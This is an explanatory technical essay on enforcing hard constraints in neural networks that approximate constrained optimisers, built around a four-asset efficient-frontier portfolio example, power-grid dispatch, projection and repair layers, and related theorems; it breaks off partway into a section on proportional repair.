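# Enforcing hard constraints in neural networks that approximate constrained optimisers

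## What a learned proxy is, and the portfolio problem used as the example

Constrained optimisation means choosing the best decision among those that respect a set of limits. An investor might want the portfolio with the highest expected return whose risk stays under a ceiling, and a grid operator might want the cheapest mix of power stations that covers demand. Software called a solver finds such decisions, usually by improving a first guess over many numerical steps. Solvers are dependable, but slow when somebody needs millions of answers. A learned proxy is a neural network that replaces the solver and maps a problem's data to an approximate solution in a single quick pass. Its answers are slightly wrong, so they can break limits that the solver's answer would have met. There are several ways to prevent this, and they differ in which limits they cover and how much they guarantee.

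### A problem that comes back with new numbers

Write z for the data of one problem and x for the decision. The task is then to

minimise f(x; z) over all x in C(z).

The objective function f is the quantity to minimise (to maximise a return, one minimises its negative). The feasible set C(z) contains every decision that meets all the constraints of problem z, and it usually changes when the data change. *End-to-End Constrained Optimization Learning* (Kotary, Fioretto and colleagues, 2021) calls a decision in this set feasible, and optimal if no other feasible decision has a lower objective value.

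In many applications, the form of the problem stays fixed for years while the data change constantly. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) gives the example of US grid operators, who solve a dispatch problem every five minutes. Simulating one possible day therefore takes 288 solves, or about 15 minutes of computing, and assessing the next day's risks in real time requires thousands of simulated days. Replacing the solver with a learned proxy cuts the time for each simulated day to about five seconds.

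The same need arises in finance. *Learning the Efficient Frontier* (Chatigny, Sergienko and colleagues, 2023) starts from Monte Carlo simulation, in which an analyst draws asset returns, correlations and client preferences at random, finds the best portfolio for each draw and averages the results. The average's error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many solves. Each solve is fast, but there are so many that their total time becomes the bottleneck.

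*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) calls this approach "amortized optimization" because it spreads the computation needed for solving over many problems. This can be worthwhile because similar problems tend to have similar solutions, which an ordinary solver does not use when it starts each problem afresh. The network is a narrower tool than the solver, however, because it is only as good as its training on the range of data it will be given.

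### The efficient-frontier problem

Palomar's *Portfolio Optimization* traces modern portfolio theory to a 1952 paper by Harry Markowitz, who held that investors should weigh expected return and risk together. The efficient frontier is the curve of portfolios that offer the highest expected return at each level of risk. Chatigny and colleagues built a learned proxy, NeuralEF, for a version of the problem with the kinds of limits portfolio managers face.

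The decision x is a list of n weights, one per asset, each the share of the money that goes into that asset. The data are:

- an expected return for each asset, collected in a list r;
- a volatility for each asset (the standard deviation of its return) and a correlation for each pair;
- a minimum and a maximum weight for each asset;
- a budget limit, which is a lower and an upper bound on the sum of all weights;
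- class caps, each an upper bound on the total weight of the assets in one class, such as shares or bonds;
- a volatility target V for the whole portfolio.

Each entry of the covariance matrix Q is the correlation between two assets times their two volatilities. The variance of the portfolio's return is x′Qx, which multiplies each entry of Q by the portfolio weights of its two assets and adds up the results. The square root of the variance is the portfolio's volatility.

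Chatigny and colleagues solve the problem in two steps. The first ignores returns and finds the least volatile portfolio that meets the linear limits, meaning the per-asset bounds, the budget limit and the class caps:

minimise ½x′Qx subject to the linear limits.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear limits. Its solution has some volatility V_min, the lowest attainable. If V_min is below the target, there is room for more risk, and the second step spends it:

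maximise r′x subject to the linear limits and √(x′Qx) ≤ V.

That is a second-order cone program, which solvers also handle well. If V_min is at or above the target, the optimiser skips the second step and returns the least volatile portfolio.

This fallback is why Chatigny and colleagues call the target soft. A portfolio may exceed it only when no less volatile portfolio exists. Suppose every asset has a volatility of 20%, all assets are perfectly correlated, and at least 81% of the money must be invested. The portfolio's volatility is then at least 0.81 × 20% = 16.2%, so a target of 15% cannot be met. A hard target would leave the problem with no solution, whereas the soft one allows the 16.2% portfolio. The effective limit is the larger of V and V_min, and Chatigny and colleagues test their network against that limit.

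The paper's printed equation for the second step caps half the variance, ½x′Qx, at V, but the code in its appendix caps the standard deviation at V, which is the form given above. At V = 0.10, the printed equation would allow a variance of up to 0.2, or a volatility of about 45%, rather than 10%. The code is almost certainly the intended version.

Each of these limits defines a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole straight line segment between any two of its points. Each linear limit keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary. The volatility limit keeps them inside an ellipsoid centred on the portfolio that holds nothing, as long as no mix of the assets is entirely riskless. *Convex Sets*, an appendix to Palomar's textbook, explains that the overlap of convex sets is also convex. The feasible set is therefore convex, so blending two feasible portfolios in any proportion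 gives another feasible one. Several methods for correcting a network's output depend on this convexity.

### Four assets, twelve limits

Chatigny and colleagues give the limits of a small instance in full:

| Asset | Class | Maximum weight | Cap on the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.591 | 0.74 |
| 2 | A | 0.749 | 0.74 |
| 3 | B | 0.412 | 0.58 |
| 4 | B | 0.545 | 0.58 |

No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to between 0.81 and 1. The problem has twelve linear limits: a minimum and a maximum for each asset, two bounds on the sum, and two class caps.

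The constraints interact. Asset 2 cannot reach its maximum of 0.749 because its class is capped at 0.74. Class B can hold at most 0.58, so class A must hold at least 0.23 for the total to reach 0.81, although the table does not list this minimum.

The paper lists no returns for this instance, so this example assumes returns of 10%, 8%, 6% and 4% for assets 1 to 4, and a volatility target too loose to affect the solution. The best portfolio puts 0.591 in asset 1, which is its maximum, 0.149 in asset 2, which brings class A to its cap, and the remaining 0.26 in asset 3. Its expected return is 8.66%. Four limits are active, meaning the optimal solution meets them exactly: the maximum on asset 1, the cap on class A, the upper bound on the total and the zero minimum on asset 4. The other eight are inactive.

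The weights 0.55, 0.15, 0.26 and 0 sum to 0.96 and satisfy every constraint, but they earn only 8.26%. The shortfall of 0.40 percentage points is the optimality gap, which measures how much worse a feasible decision is than the best attainable one. Van Hentenryck divides the gap by the best value, which gives 4.6%. A violation is the amount by which a decision exceeds a limit. It needs to be measured separately from the gap because it may make the portfolio unusable, whereas a gap reduces the return.

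The same instance also shows why the problem is hard to learn. If the return on asset 2 rises from just under 10% to just over it, the best portfolio jumps. Asset 2 takes the whole 0.74 of class A, and asset 1 drops from 0.591 to zero. Chatigny and colleagues point out that the number of such jumps grows factorially with the number of assets, and they traced most of their network's largest errors to regions where the allocation changes abruptly.

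### Two ways to train the network

The network's output is written x̂(z) and the solver's answer x*(z). The first way to train the network is imitation, which machine-learning papers usually call supervised learning. The developer solves a large number of problems in advance, then adjusts the network to minimise the average of ‖x̂(z) − x*(z)‖², the squared distance between the two answers. The second way is the direct method, usually called self-supervised learning, which needs no solved examples because it minimises the average of the objective itself, f(x̂(z); z).

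Imitation gives a smooth, stable training signal, but it requires a supply of solved examples. Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Thrills*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation, since one must solve the task many times to avoid solving it. For a power grid with 30,000 nodes, Van Hentenryck reports 65.9 hours of solver time to label 50,000 problems, and well under an hour to train the network on them.

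Distance from the solver's answer is also an imperfect measure of quality. In the four-asset instance, shifting 0.01 of weight from asset 1 to asset 4 loses three times as much return as shifting it from asset 1 to asset 2, yet both errors are equally far from the solver's answer. Imitation is also harder when a problem has several optimal solutions, because the examples may train the network towards different ones.

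Direct minimisation avoids these difficulties. New training problems take almost no effort to generate, so *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) proposes drawing a new set for every pass. However, Amos notes that direct minimisation can get stuck in a poor local optimum because training follows the local slope of the objective.

Nguyen and colleagues combine the two approaches by first training the network to imitate a small number of inexact solutions that are quick to compute, then training it directly on the objective. On a synthetic benchmark this took 480 seconds, including labelling, compared with 28,308 seconds for imitation with high-quality labels, a factor of 59. A simple method that used only direct training reached the same level of performance in 180 seconds. Starting that method with imitation improved its final solutions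 but did not shorten the run.

### A penalty in training, or a limit on the output

Direct minimisation cannot work on the objective alone. A network that only seeks return will put ever more weight on everything, so the limits have to enter somewhere. The simplest place is the training loss, as a penalty:

f(x̂; z) + ρ × (violation)²,

where ρ sets how heavily a violation counts. Developers often add the same term when they train by imitation.

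A penalty discourages violations without excluding them. For example, if one asset has an expected return of 8% and its class is capped at 0.74, minimising −0.08x + ρ(x − 0.74)² above the cap gives x = 0.74 + 0.04/ρ. Even a perfectly trained network therefore overshoots the cap, by 0.04 at ρ = 1 and by 0.0004 at ρ = 100. The overshoot vanishes only as ρ grows without bound, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a very large ρ makes the training problem badly conditioned and hard to solve. Real networks also add their own errors. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), a penalty's effect depends on its weight, how well the training went and how much of the problem range the training data covered. Van Hentenryck says that networks trained with automatically tuned penalties break fewer limits, sometimes far fewer, but almost always break some on new problems.

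The alternative is to use an enforcement layer, a computation that follows the network and changes its raw output to meet the limits. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, replaces the raw output with the nearest point of the feasible set. A developer can attach such a layer to a trained network or train the network with the layer in place, so that training takes the correction into account.

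If the layer enforces the limits exactly, the decision meets them however poorly the network is trained, and poor training only increases the optimality gap. The layer takes computing time, and Nguyen and colleagues add that iterative layers complicate training.

### The NeuralEF network

NeuralEF is a transformer that learns by imitation. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models, but NeuralEF's tokens stand for assets instead of words. Each token is a list of numbers giving one asset's return, volatility, bounds and class, along with the portfolio-wide correlations, class caps, budget limit and volatility target. The network returns one weight per asset, and its attention mechanism lets each weight depend on all the other assets. This design accepts portfolios of different sizes, which ranged from two to twelve assets in training.

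Chatigny and colleagues clean up the data before it enters the network. They lower any asset maximum that exceeds its class cap, as with asset 2 above, so that equivalent problems look alike. They also sort the assets by expected return, because assets with high returns tend to receive the most weight. Sorting the assets sped up training.

The network is small, with 7.9 million parameters. Chatigny and colleagues trained it on about a billion solved examples for 336 hours on one graphics processor. They drew the examples at random from stated ranges, with volatility targets between 5% and 15%, and gave extra weight to portfolios with many assets. They left out every problem that had no solution or on which the solver failed, so the results apply only to problems the solver could solve. In NeuralEF, a reallocation step after the network enforces the per-asset bounds and the budget limit. No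 such step enforces the class caps or the volatility limit, so meeting them depends on what the network learned from the examples.

### Power-grid dispatch

Much of the evidence on enforcement comes from work on electricity. The economic dispatch problem that Van Hentenryck describes is to choose how much power each generator should produce so that the total cost is as low as possible. Supply must equal demand exactly, and every generator must stay between zero and its maximum. This is mathematically close to choosing a fully invested portfolio, with generators in place of assets and demand in place of the total of 1. Operators also require spare capacity in reserve. They treat the limits on power lines as soft in yet another sense, meaning that the schedule may overload a line but incurs a large penalty in the objective if it does.

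Van Hentenryck's test grids have up to 30,000 nodes and more than 4,000 generators, while NeuralEF's problems have at most twelve assets.

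## What an error in the network's output can break and what it cannot

Somebody who relies on a learned proxy could want any of five guarantees:

- exact feasibility, meaning that the output meets every limit for every input;
- feasibility within a tolerance, meaning that no violation is larger than a small stated amount, the tolerance;
- accurate weights, meaning that the portfolio is close to the solver's;
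- a small optimality gap, even if the weights differ from the solver's;
- real-world compliance, meaning that the quantity behind the limit, such as next year's actual volatility, stays within it.

A small error in the weights leaves some of these intact and breaks others. Let e = x̂ − x* be the approximation error, the network's weights minus the solver's, and let ‖e‖ be its length. For a linear limit a′x ≤ b, the error changes the left-hand side by a′e, which is at most ‖a‖ × ‖e‖ in size. For a cap on the total weight of a class of k assets, a has k ones and zeros elsewhere, so the error changes that total by at most √k × ‖e‖.

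The volatility of x* + e is at most the volatility of x* plus that of e, and the volatility of e is at most the largest asset volatility times the sum of the absolute errors. If no asset's volatility exceeds 20% and the absolute errors sum to 0.01, the portfolio's volatility rises by at most 0.2 percentage points. A similar bound holds for the return. Accurate weights keep both the constraint violation and the change in return small, but they do not guarantee that the constraints hold exactly.

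### Why the raw output breaks an active limit half the time

Suppose that one linear limit is active, so a′x* = b. The raw output then gives

a′x̂ = a′x* + a′e = b + a′e,

and it breaks the limit exactly when a′e is positive. Suppose also that the errors are symmetric about zero, so that e is as likely as −e. Then a′e is positive as often as it is negative, and if it is almost never exactly zero, the network breaks the limit half the time. Dividing every error by a thousand makes the violations a thousand times smaller but changes none of their signs, so the frequency stays at one half.

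Active limits are normal in optimisation because the solver pushes the decision as far as the limits allow. Min and Azizan (2024) likewise warn in *HardNet* that a network may break limits wherever the function it imitates barely meets them.

When several limits are active, the output satisfies them all only if every a′e has the right sign. If the signs are independent, all k limits hold with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the output breaks at least one of four limits 94% of the time and at least one of ten 99.9% of the time. But the signs are not independent when the limits share assets. For two limits and normally distributed errors, the probability that both hold is 1/4 + arcsin(c)/(2π), where c is the correlation between the two values of a′e.

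In the four-asset instance, the optimum is 0.591, 0.149, 0.26 and 0, and four limits are active. The errors must satisfy e₁ ≤ 0, e₁ + e₂ ≤ 0, e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ ≤ 0 and e₄ ≥ 0. If the four errors are independent and normal with the same small spread, the probabilities are as follows:

| Active limits counted | Chance of breaking at least one |
|---|---|
| Maximum on asset 1 | 50% |
| The above and the cap on class A | 62.5% |
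| The above and the upper bound on the total | 70.8% |
| The above and the zero minimum on asset 4 | 88.3% |

The cap on class A adds only 12.5 points because an error that lowers asset 1 helps with both limits. The minimum on asset 4 adds more because raising asset 4 also raises the total. Equalities are worse still because a raw output with continuous random errors almost never satisfies them, as when the weights must sum to exactly 1 or a grid's supply must equal its demand.

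Real errors are not perfectly symmetric. NeuralEF's network ends in a sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, so its raw weights cannot be negative. Penalties in training also push outputs toward the inside of the allowed region. *SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested such a penalty on a robotics task in which a network spreads force over four contact points and each force must respect a friction limit. A plain network broke a limit on 31% of the test inputs, and a network trained with a penalty did so on 0.19%. The penalised network's largest violation was still 0.042 newtons, about 40,000 times the tolerance used to count violations.

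### What a tolerance or a safety margin changes

With a tolerance t, the output fails only when a′e exceeds t. If a′e is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the failure rate is the standard normal distribution's upper tail beyond t/s. That is 46% for a tolerance of s/10, 16% for s, and 0.13% for 3s. A tolerance therefore helps only if it is at least comparable to the error, and a reported violation rate means little without its tolerance. For example, if s is 0.005 for a class total, a tolerance of one millionth leaves the failure rate at almost one half, while a tolerance of 0.015 cuts it to about one in 740.

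A developer can get the same effect without loosening the limit by training the network on stricter limits than the real ones. Bae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Universal Approximation of Parametric Optimization via Neural Networks*, tested this on randomly generated linear and quadratic programs. As they tightened the limits, the share of outputs that met the original ones rose to 100%. They conclude that the strategy guarantees feasibility, but the experiment can't establish this because it covers only sampled problems. The margin between the stricter and real limits guarantees exact feasibility only if it exceeds the largest error over every possible input, which requires a proven bound on that error.

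Margins also reduce the expected return. In the four-asset instance, lowering the cap on class A by 0.01 moves 0.01 of weight from asset 2 to asset 3 and cuts the expected return by 0.02 percentage points. Some limits cannot have a margin, such as the requirement that a portfolio be fully invested, because its weights must total exactly 1.

### Projection never increases the error

An enforcement layer moves the network's output to make it exactly feasible, which might make it less accurate. Orthogonal projection avoids this loss if the feasible set C is convex and closed (meaning it includes its boundary). The projection replaces the raw output x̂ with p, the nearest point of C, and p is at least as close to the optimum as x̂ was.

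The proof has two steps. Take any feasible y. By convexity, the point p + t(y − p) is feasible for every t between 0 and 1, so it cannot be closer to x̂ than p is:

‖x̂ − p − t(y − p)‖² ≥ ‖x̂ − p‖².

Expanding the left side and dividing by t gives −2(x̂ − p)′(y − p) + t‖y − p‖² ≥ 0. As t goes to zero, this becomes (x̂ − p)′(y − p) ≤ 0, so the angle at p between the raw output and any feasible point is at least 90 degrees.

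Now put y = x* and expand the squared distance from the raw output to the optimum:

‖x̂ − x*‖² = ‖x̂ − p‖² + ‖p − x*‖² + 2(x̂ − p)′(p − x*).

The last term is zero or positive by the first step, so ‖p − x*‖² ≤ ‖x̂ − x*‖² − ‖x̂ − p‖². The squared error falls by at least the squared length of the correction. Min and Azizan prove the inequality from the same obtuse triangle.

The proof requires the optimum to be feasible and the set to be convex. Without convexity, the nearest feasible point can be further from the optimum than the raw output was, but at most twice as far, because the raw output is at least as close to that point as to the optimum. The inequality also applies only to straight-line distance. Min and Azizan's bound allows the largest error in any single weight to grow by a factor of up to √n, which is about 3.5 for twelve assets.

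### Pulling towards an anchor can enlarge the error

Finding the nearest feasible point can take a lot of computation. A correction that takes less computation moves the output in a straight line towards an anchor, a point known to be feasible, until every limit holds. The result is feasible, but the anchor may lie in a poor direction.

Suppose the network for the four-asset instance puts 0.01 too much in asset 2 and 0.01 too little in asset 3. Class A then holds 0.75, which is 0.01 over its cap. Let the anchor be 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, which puts 0.70 in class A. Bringing class A down to 0.74 means moving each of the four weights a fifth of the way to its anchor value.

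| Portfolio | Weights | Distance from the optimum | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's optimum | 0.591, 0.149, 0.260, 0 | 0 | 8.66% |
| Raw output | 0.591, 0.159, 0.250, 0 | 0.014 | 8.68% |
| After projection | 0.586, 0.154, 0.250, 0 | 0.012 | 8.59% |
| After the pull to the anchor | 0.543, 0.197, 0.230, 0.030 | 0.080 | 8.51% |

The pull multiplies the error by 5.7, while projection reduces it slightly. Projection still loses some return, because it minimises distance and ignores what each asset earns. The raw output earns more than the optimum only because it breaks the cap.

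There is a general bound on the damage. Let m be the anchor's room, the radius of the largest ball around it that fits inside the feasible set, and let R be the distance from the anchor to the corrected point. Because the set is convex, a flat boundary passes through the corrected point with every feasible decision on one side. The optimum is on that side, so the raw output lies beyond the boundary by at most ‖e‖. The anchor lies at least m inside it. By similar triangles, the correction has a length of at most (R/m) × ‖e‖, and the final error is at most

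(1 + R/m) × ‖e‖.

When the anchor is close to a limit, a small error in the network's output can therefore cause a large correction. The weights of the anchor in the example sum to exactly 1, which is the upper bound on the total. If the raw output summed to 1.001, every point on the line from it to the anchor, except the anchor itself, would exceed the bound, and the correction would discard the network's answer entirely.

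The practical loss can be much smaller. Oh and colleagues compared their projection-based layer with RAYEN, an existing layer that scales outputs towards an interior point, on steering a simulated aircraft past an obstacle. The average cost was 167.7 with their layer and 169.0 with RAYEN, a difference of under 1%. Both networks were trained with their layers attached, which probably let the RAYEN network learn to avoid pulls that would raise the cost.

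NeuralEF's reallocation step is not a projection either. Chatigny and colleagues report that when the network ranks the assets wrongly, the step can spread the error to other assets and leave a larger total error than if the output had not been corrected.

### A feasible answer can be useless

Satisfying the constraints exactly does not guarantee any minimum solution quality. Min and Azizan give the example of a network whose output must stay below 1. If the network always returns the same number below 1, it satisfies the constraint but has learned nothing.

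A portfolio layer can meet every limit without using the network's output. In the four-asset instance, the weights 0, 0.23, 0.035 and 0.545 meet all twelve limits but earn 4.23%, less than half of the attainable 8.66%. A layer that returned these weights for every set of expected returns would never break a limit. Even if the limits changed between problems, a layer could ignore the network and always return the least volatile portfolio, which is feasible by definition under the soft volatility target.

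Real methods can also satisfy the constraints without producing equally good solutions. In one of Min and Azizan's experiments, a simulated vehicle had to steer around two obstacles. Their constrained network and a conventional safety filter, which makes the smallest safe change to a standard controller, both stayed within the safety limits in every run. The average objective value, where lower is better, was 948 for the filter and 519 for the network.

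The objective value is just as misleading when the solution is infeasible. On a minimisation problem with 100 variables, a plain network reached a lower value than the solver (−27.4 against −14.3) but violated all 50 equality constraints.

Real-world compliance also depends on whether the numbers in the limit are right, and correcting the network's output cannot fix them if they are wrong. A portfolio can meet a volatility limit computed from an estimated covariance matrix and still be more volatile than the limit allows. In *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections*, Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026) study a more extreme case, in which nobody has a formula for the limit and a network estimates it from data. Their correction is exact for a slightly altered feasible set, and they bound the distance between that set and the true one.

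### Where the best portfolio jumps

Sometimes no ordinary network can produce accurate weights. Suppose a fully invested portfolio has two assets and no risk limit binds. Let d be the expected return of asset 1 minus that of asset 2. The solver puts everything in asset 2 when d is negative and everything in asset 1 when d is positive. At d = 0, every split is optimal.

Ordinary neural networks are continuous, so a tiny change in the input makes only a tiny change in the output. Suppose the correct weight in asset 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at d = 0, where the network's weight is w. The network's error is then about w just below zero and about 1 − w just above it, and one of these is at least 1/2. For a jump of any size J, the two errors must add up to at least J, so one of them must be at least J/2. More training data or a larger network cannot change this.

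The lost return is tiny, though. Suppose the network moves linearly from asset 2 to asset 1 as d goes from −h to h. At a negative d it wrongly holds (h − |d|)/2h in asset 1, and each unit of that weight loses |d|, so the loss is

|d| × (h − |d|) / 2h.

The loss in expected return is largest at |d| = h/2, where it equals h/8. If h is 0.1 percentage points, the network can misplace nearly half the portfolio, but the loss never exceeds 0.0125 percentage points, or 1.25 cents a year on 100 dollars. The network also breaks no limit, because every output between the two feasible portfolios is a blend of them. Chatigny and colleagues found something similar in NeuralEF, where wrong weights near jumps often left return and volatility almost unchanged.

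Half-wrong weights probably don't matter to an analyst who wants the average return over many simulated markets, but they may matter to an investor who trades on them, because they would lead to quite different orders from the solver's weights.

A volatility limit can shrink or remove the jump. Suppose the two assets are uncorrelated, each with a volatility of 20%, and the limit is 15%. Neither asset can then take more than 0.677 of the money, so the jump falls from 1 to 0.354. If the limit is 10% and the investor may leave money uninvested, the jump disappears, because the best weights are proportional to the expected returns and change smoothly as one expected return overtakes the other.

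### Berge's maximum theorem

The contrast between jumping weights and a steady return is an instance of a general result, the maximum theorem of the mathematician Claude Berge. Bae and colleagues restate it for a minimisation problem with objective f(x; z) and feasible set C(z). It has these conditions:

- f is continuous in the decision and the data together;
- for every z, the feasible set is non-empty and compact, which for lists of weights means closed and bounded;
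- the feasible set changes continuously with z, so a small change in the data neither creates feasible decisions far from all the old ones nor removes an old one without leaving another close by.

Under these conditions, the best attainable value is a continuous function of z. The set of optimal decisions is only upper hemicontinuous, which means that after a small change in the data, every optimal decision is close to one that was optimal before. However, a decision that was optimal before the change may have no optimal decision near it afterward. At the tie, for example, an even split between the two assets is optimal, but as soon as d moves away from zero, no optimal portfolio is near it. *Learning based convex approximation for constrained parametric optimization* (2025) uses the same theorem to distinguish the continuous value from the solution, which may be discontinuous.

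If the optimum is unique for every z, the solution is continuous in z, and Bae and colleagues point out that networks can then approximate it everywhere. For example, the least volatile portfolio is unique if no combination of the assets, including short positions, is riskless. Maximising return has a linear objective, so several portfolios can tie for the optimum.

When the optimal value is continuous in the inputs, a small change in them can only slightly change the quantity being optimised, but it can sharply change other properties of the solution. For example, two perfectly correlated assets have volatilities of 20.0% and 20.1%, and a fully invested portfolio has a target volatility of 15%. No mix can meet the target, so the efficient-frontier problem falls back to the least volatile portfolio, which is entirely in the first asset. If the two volatilities are swapped, all the money moves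 to the second. The lowest attainable volatility is unchanged, but if the first asset returns 10% and the second 4%, the expected return drops by six percentage points. A network that splits the money evenly near this tie is three percentage points away from the solver's return on either side.

### What a plain network can achieve near a jump

Bae and colleagues use Berge's theorem to show which guarantees still hold where the solver's answer jumps. They interpolate linearly between the solutions of a set of examples, which gives a function that is continuous even at the jump. A network built from standard piecewise linear units can represent this function exactly. For convex problems that meet Berge's conditions, they prove that both the constraint violation and the loss in objective value fall below any chosen level once the examples are dense enough. In their version of the two-asset problem,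 the loss is less than a quarter of the spacing between neighbouring examples. In principle, a network can therefore satisfy the constraints within a tolerance and lose little objective value without any enforcement layer, even where it cannot output accurate asset weights.

If the feasible set is not convex, interpolating between feasible decisions can give an infeasible one. In another of their examples, the only feasible decisions are 1 and 3, and both are optimal. Interpolating between them can give 2, which is neither feasible nor good. A portfolio rule such as "hold at least 5% of an asset or none of it" creates the same problem.

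Nor could anyone supply training examples as densely as the theorem requires for a realistic portfolio. Twelve assets have 12 returns, 12 volatilities and 66 correlations, which makes 90 numbers before counting any limits. Trying just two values of each would take about 10²⁷ examples, and Chatigny and colleagues used a billion. NeuralEF's accuracy must therefore come from the network generalising well between distant examples, which the theorem does not cover.

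### Universal approximation under constraints

An enforcement layer restricts what a network can output, so it might also rule out good answers. Universal approximation theorems address this concern. In the classical version, for any continuous function on a compact set of inputs and any ε > 0, some network stays within ε of that function everywhere on that set.

Min and Azizan prove that this property still holds with two kinds of enforcement layer. The first projects the output orthogonally onto a convex feasible set. By the projection inequality, if a plain network is within ε of a target that meets the limits, the projected network is too. The second applies a one-pass formula for linear limits, which can enlarge the error by a factor of at most 1 + 2κ. Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of the limits' coefficients, and it measures how unevenly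 the matrix stretches different directions. For the cap on class A and the budget limit together, κ is 2.6 and the factor is 6.2. The classical theorem ensures that a plain network 6.2 times as accurate exists, which is enough to offset the enlargement.

The formula's theorem requires the coefficients to vary continuously with the data and the limits to be linearly independent, so there can be no more limits than outputs. A lower and an upper bound on the same quantity count as one limit. Even so, the four-asset instance has seven limits (four asset ranges, the budget limit and two class caps) for four weights, so the theorem cannot cover them all at once, but the projection version can.

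SOC-Net, which Oh and colleagues published in November 2026, extends this to second-order cone limits, the family that includes the volatility limit. They prove that its output is feasible for every input and that the correction multiplies the largest error by at most a fixed factor, again a ratio of singular values. For universal approximation, the range of inputs must be compact, the limits' coefficients must vary continuously and have constant rank, and the correction must also vary continuously. The limits must also be separable, which roughly means that the layer can correct each one independently. A volatility limit on all the assets is not separable from a class cap on some of them, so the theorem covers the volatility limit alone, not the full efficient-frontier problem.

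These results show that a suitable network exists, but training may not find it. Oh and colleagues' theorem also applies only to continuous targets, as does Min and Azizan's when it bounds the error at every input, and the solver's answer to the efficient-frontier problem is not continuous. Better proofs could not remove this restriction, because a continuous network followed by a continuous correction is still continuous, and any continuous function is wrong by at least half the jump in the solver's answer somewhere near a tie.

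Min and Azizan also prove a version for average error that allows targets with jumps. In the two-asset problem, the squared error in asset 1's weight, integrated over d, is h/6. This goes to zero as the transition narrows, while the largest error stays at one half. The average-error theorem therefore applies to the solver's answer even when it jumps, but it does not guarantee that the weights are accurate for any particular input.

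## Enforcing budget, asset and class limits by reallocating the output

Limits on single portfolio weights and on sums of weights are the easiest to enforce exactly, because a layer can meet them by moving money between assets with simple arithmetic, without solving an optimisation problem. The rule for moving the money determines which of these limits the output satisfies at the same time.

### Softmax and clipping

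Softmax is the usual last step of a network that outputs shares. It turns n raw numbers s₁, …, sₙ into

xᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1, however badly the network is trained. The portfolio is therefore fully invested and has no short positions, but softmax doesn't enforce asset or class limits. For example, it can put 0.9 in an asset whose maximum is 0.591.

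Softmax also cannot return a weight of exactly zero, but the best portfolio in the four-asset instance holds none of asset 4. Values near zero can also cause problems. *Deep Declarative Risk Budgeting Portfolios* (2025) uses softmax to set each asset's share of the portfolio's risk, and reports that the subsequent optimisation became unstable when shares could come arbitrarily close to zero. It therefore uses a bounded softmax that keeps every share above a floor. One formula that does this is m + (1 − nm)xᵢ, where the floor m must be below 1/n.

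Clipping replaces each weight with the nearest value between the asset's minimum and maximum. It enforces the bounds on single assets but not the total, and combining it with softmax does not guarantee both. Suppose softmax gives 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. Clipping lowers the first weight to its maximum of 0.591, which leaves a total of 0.891. Dividing every weight by 0.891 brings the total back to 1 but raises the first weight to 0.663, above its maximum.

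Warin (2022), in *Deep learning for efficient frontier calculation in finance*, tested a network that clipped each portfolio weight to its limits and used a training penalty to push the total towards 1. The test had four assets, each with a weight between 0.1 and 0.6, and monthly trading over ten years. Warin concluded that this network could not respect the constraints. The penalty multiplied every deviation by 10,000, so the reported values imply that the total missed 1 by only 0.04 to 0.11 percentage points on an average date. But when the only goal was to maximise expected final wealth, the network also performed worse, reaching 1.397 compared with 1.474 for a network with an exact repair.

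That repair adjusts the assets one at a time. It adds the whole shortage to the first asset (or subtracts the whole excess), stops at the asset's bound, and carries any remainder to the next. A remainder is left at the end only if every asset has reached its bound, so the method always works when the minimums sum to at most 1 and the maximums to at least 1. The assets adjusted first receive most of the change, so Warin suggests a random order to avoid favouring any of them.

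### NeuralEF's greedy reallocation

NeuralEF's reallocation step, which Chatigny and colleagues call DGAR, uses the network's own output to choose the order:

1. Clip each weight to the asset's minimum and maximum.
2. Rank the assets by proposed weight, largest first.
3. If the total is above its upper bound, go down the ranking and add up the weights. Trim the asset at which the running total crosses the bound, and set every asset below it to zero.
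4. If the total is below its lower bound, go down the ranking and raise each asset as far as its maximum until the shortage is gone.

In the four-asset example, the total must lie between 0.81 and 1. A proposal of 0.55, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 sums to 1.05, so the step lowers asset 4 from 0.05 to 0, which brings the total to 1. A proposal of 0.40, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 sums to 0.75, so the step raises asset 1 from 0.40 to 0.46, which brings the total to 0.81. Sorting is the slowest part, and the computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of assets.

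DGAR does not check the class caps. The proposal 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 is within every asset's bounds and sums to 1, so DGAR leaves it unchanged, although class A then holds 0.75 against a cap of 0.74. DGAR can also create a class violation. The proposal 0.55, 0.18, 0.03 and 0.03 puts 0.73 in class A but sums to only 0.79. DGAR adds 0.02 to asset 1, which raises class A to 0.75.

The printed equations also fail when an asset has a positive minimum. For example, three assets might have proposed values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, with a minimum of 0.1 for the third and a maximum total of 1. The running totals are 0.6, 1.1 and 1.2. The first asset keeps its 0.6, and the second drops to 0.5 + (1 − 1.1) = 0.4. For the third, the formula gives 0.1 + (1 − 1.2) = −0.1, which it then raises to zero instead of to the asset's minimum. The result is 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which violates the third asset's minimum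 even though the first step had enforced it. No later step corrects this, because the total is already within its bounds.

This contradicts the paper's statement that DGAR guarantees all the linear limits except the class caps, but it probably did not affect the experiments. The solver script in the paper's appendix sets every asset minimum to zero, and the table of training ranges gives no range for them. A simple fix is to set the minimums aside first and run the greedy step on what remains, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

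### Proportional repair

Power-grid dispatch has the same kind of limits. Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023), in *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch*, built a network called E2ELR (End-to-End Learning and Repair) that shares any correction among all generators. Let each xᵢ lie between its minimum lᵢ and maximum uᵢ, and let D be the required total. If the sum of the xᵢ is too high, the repair lowers every value by the same fraction of its distance to its minimum:

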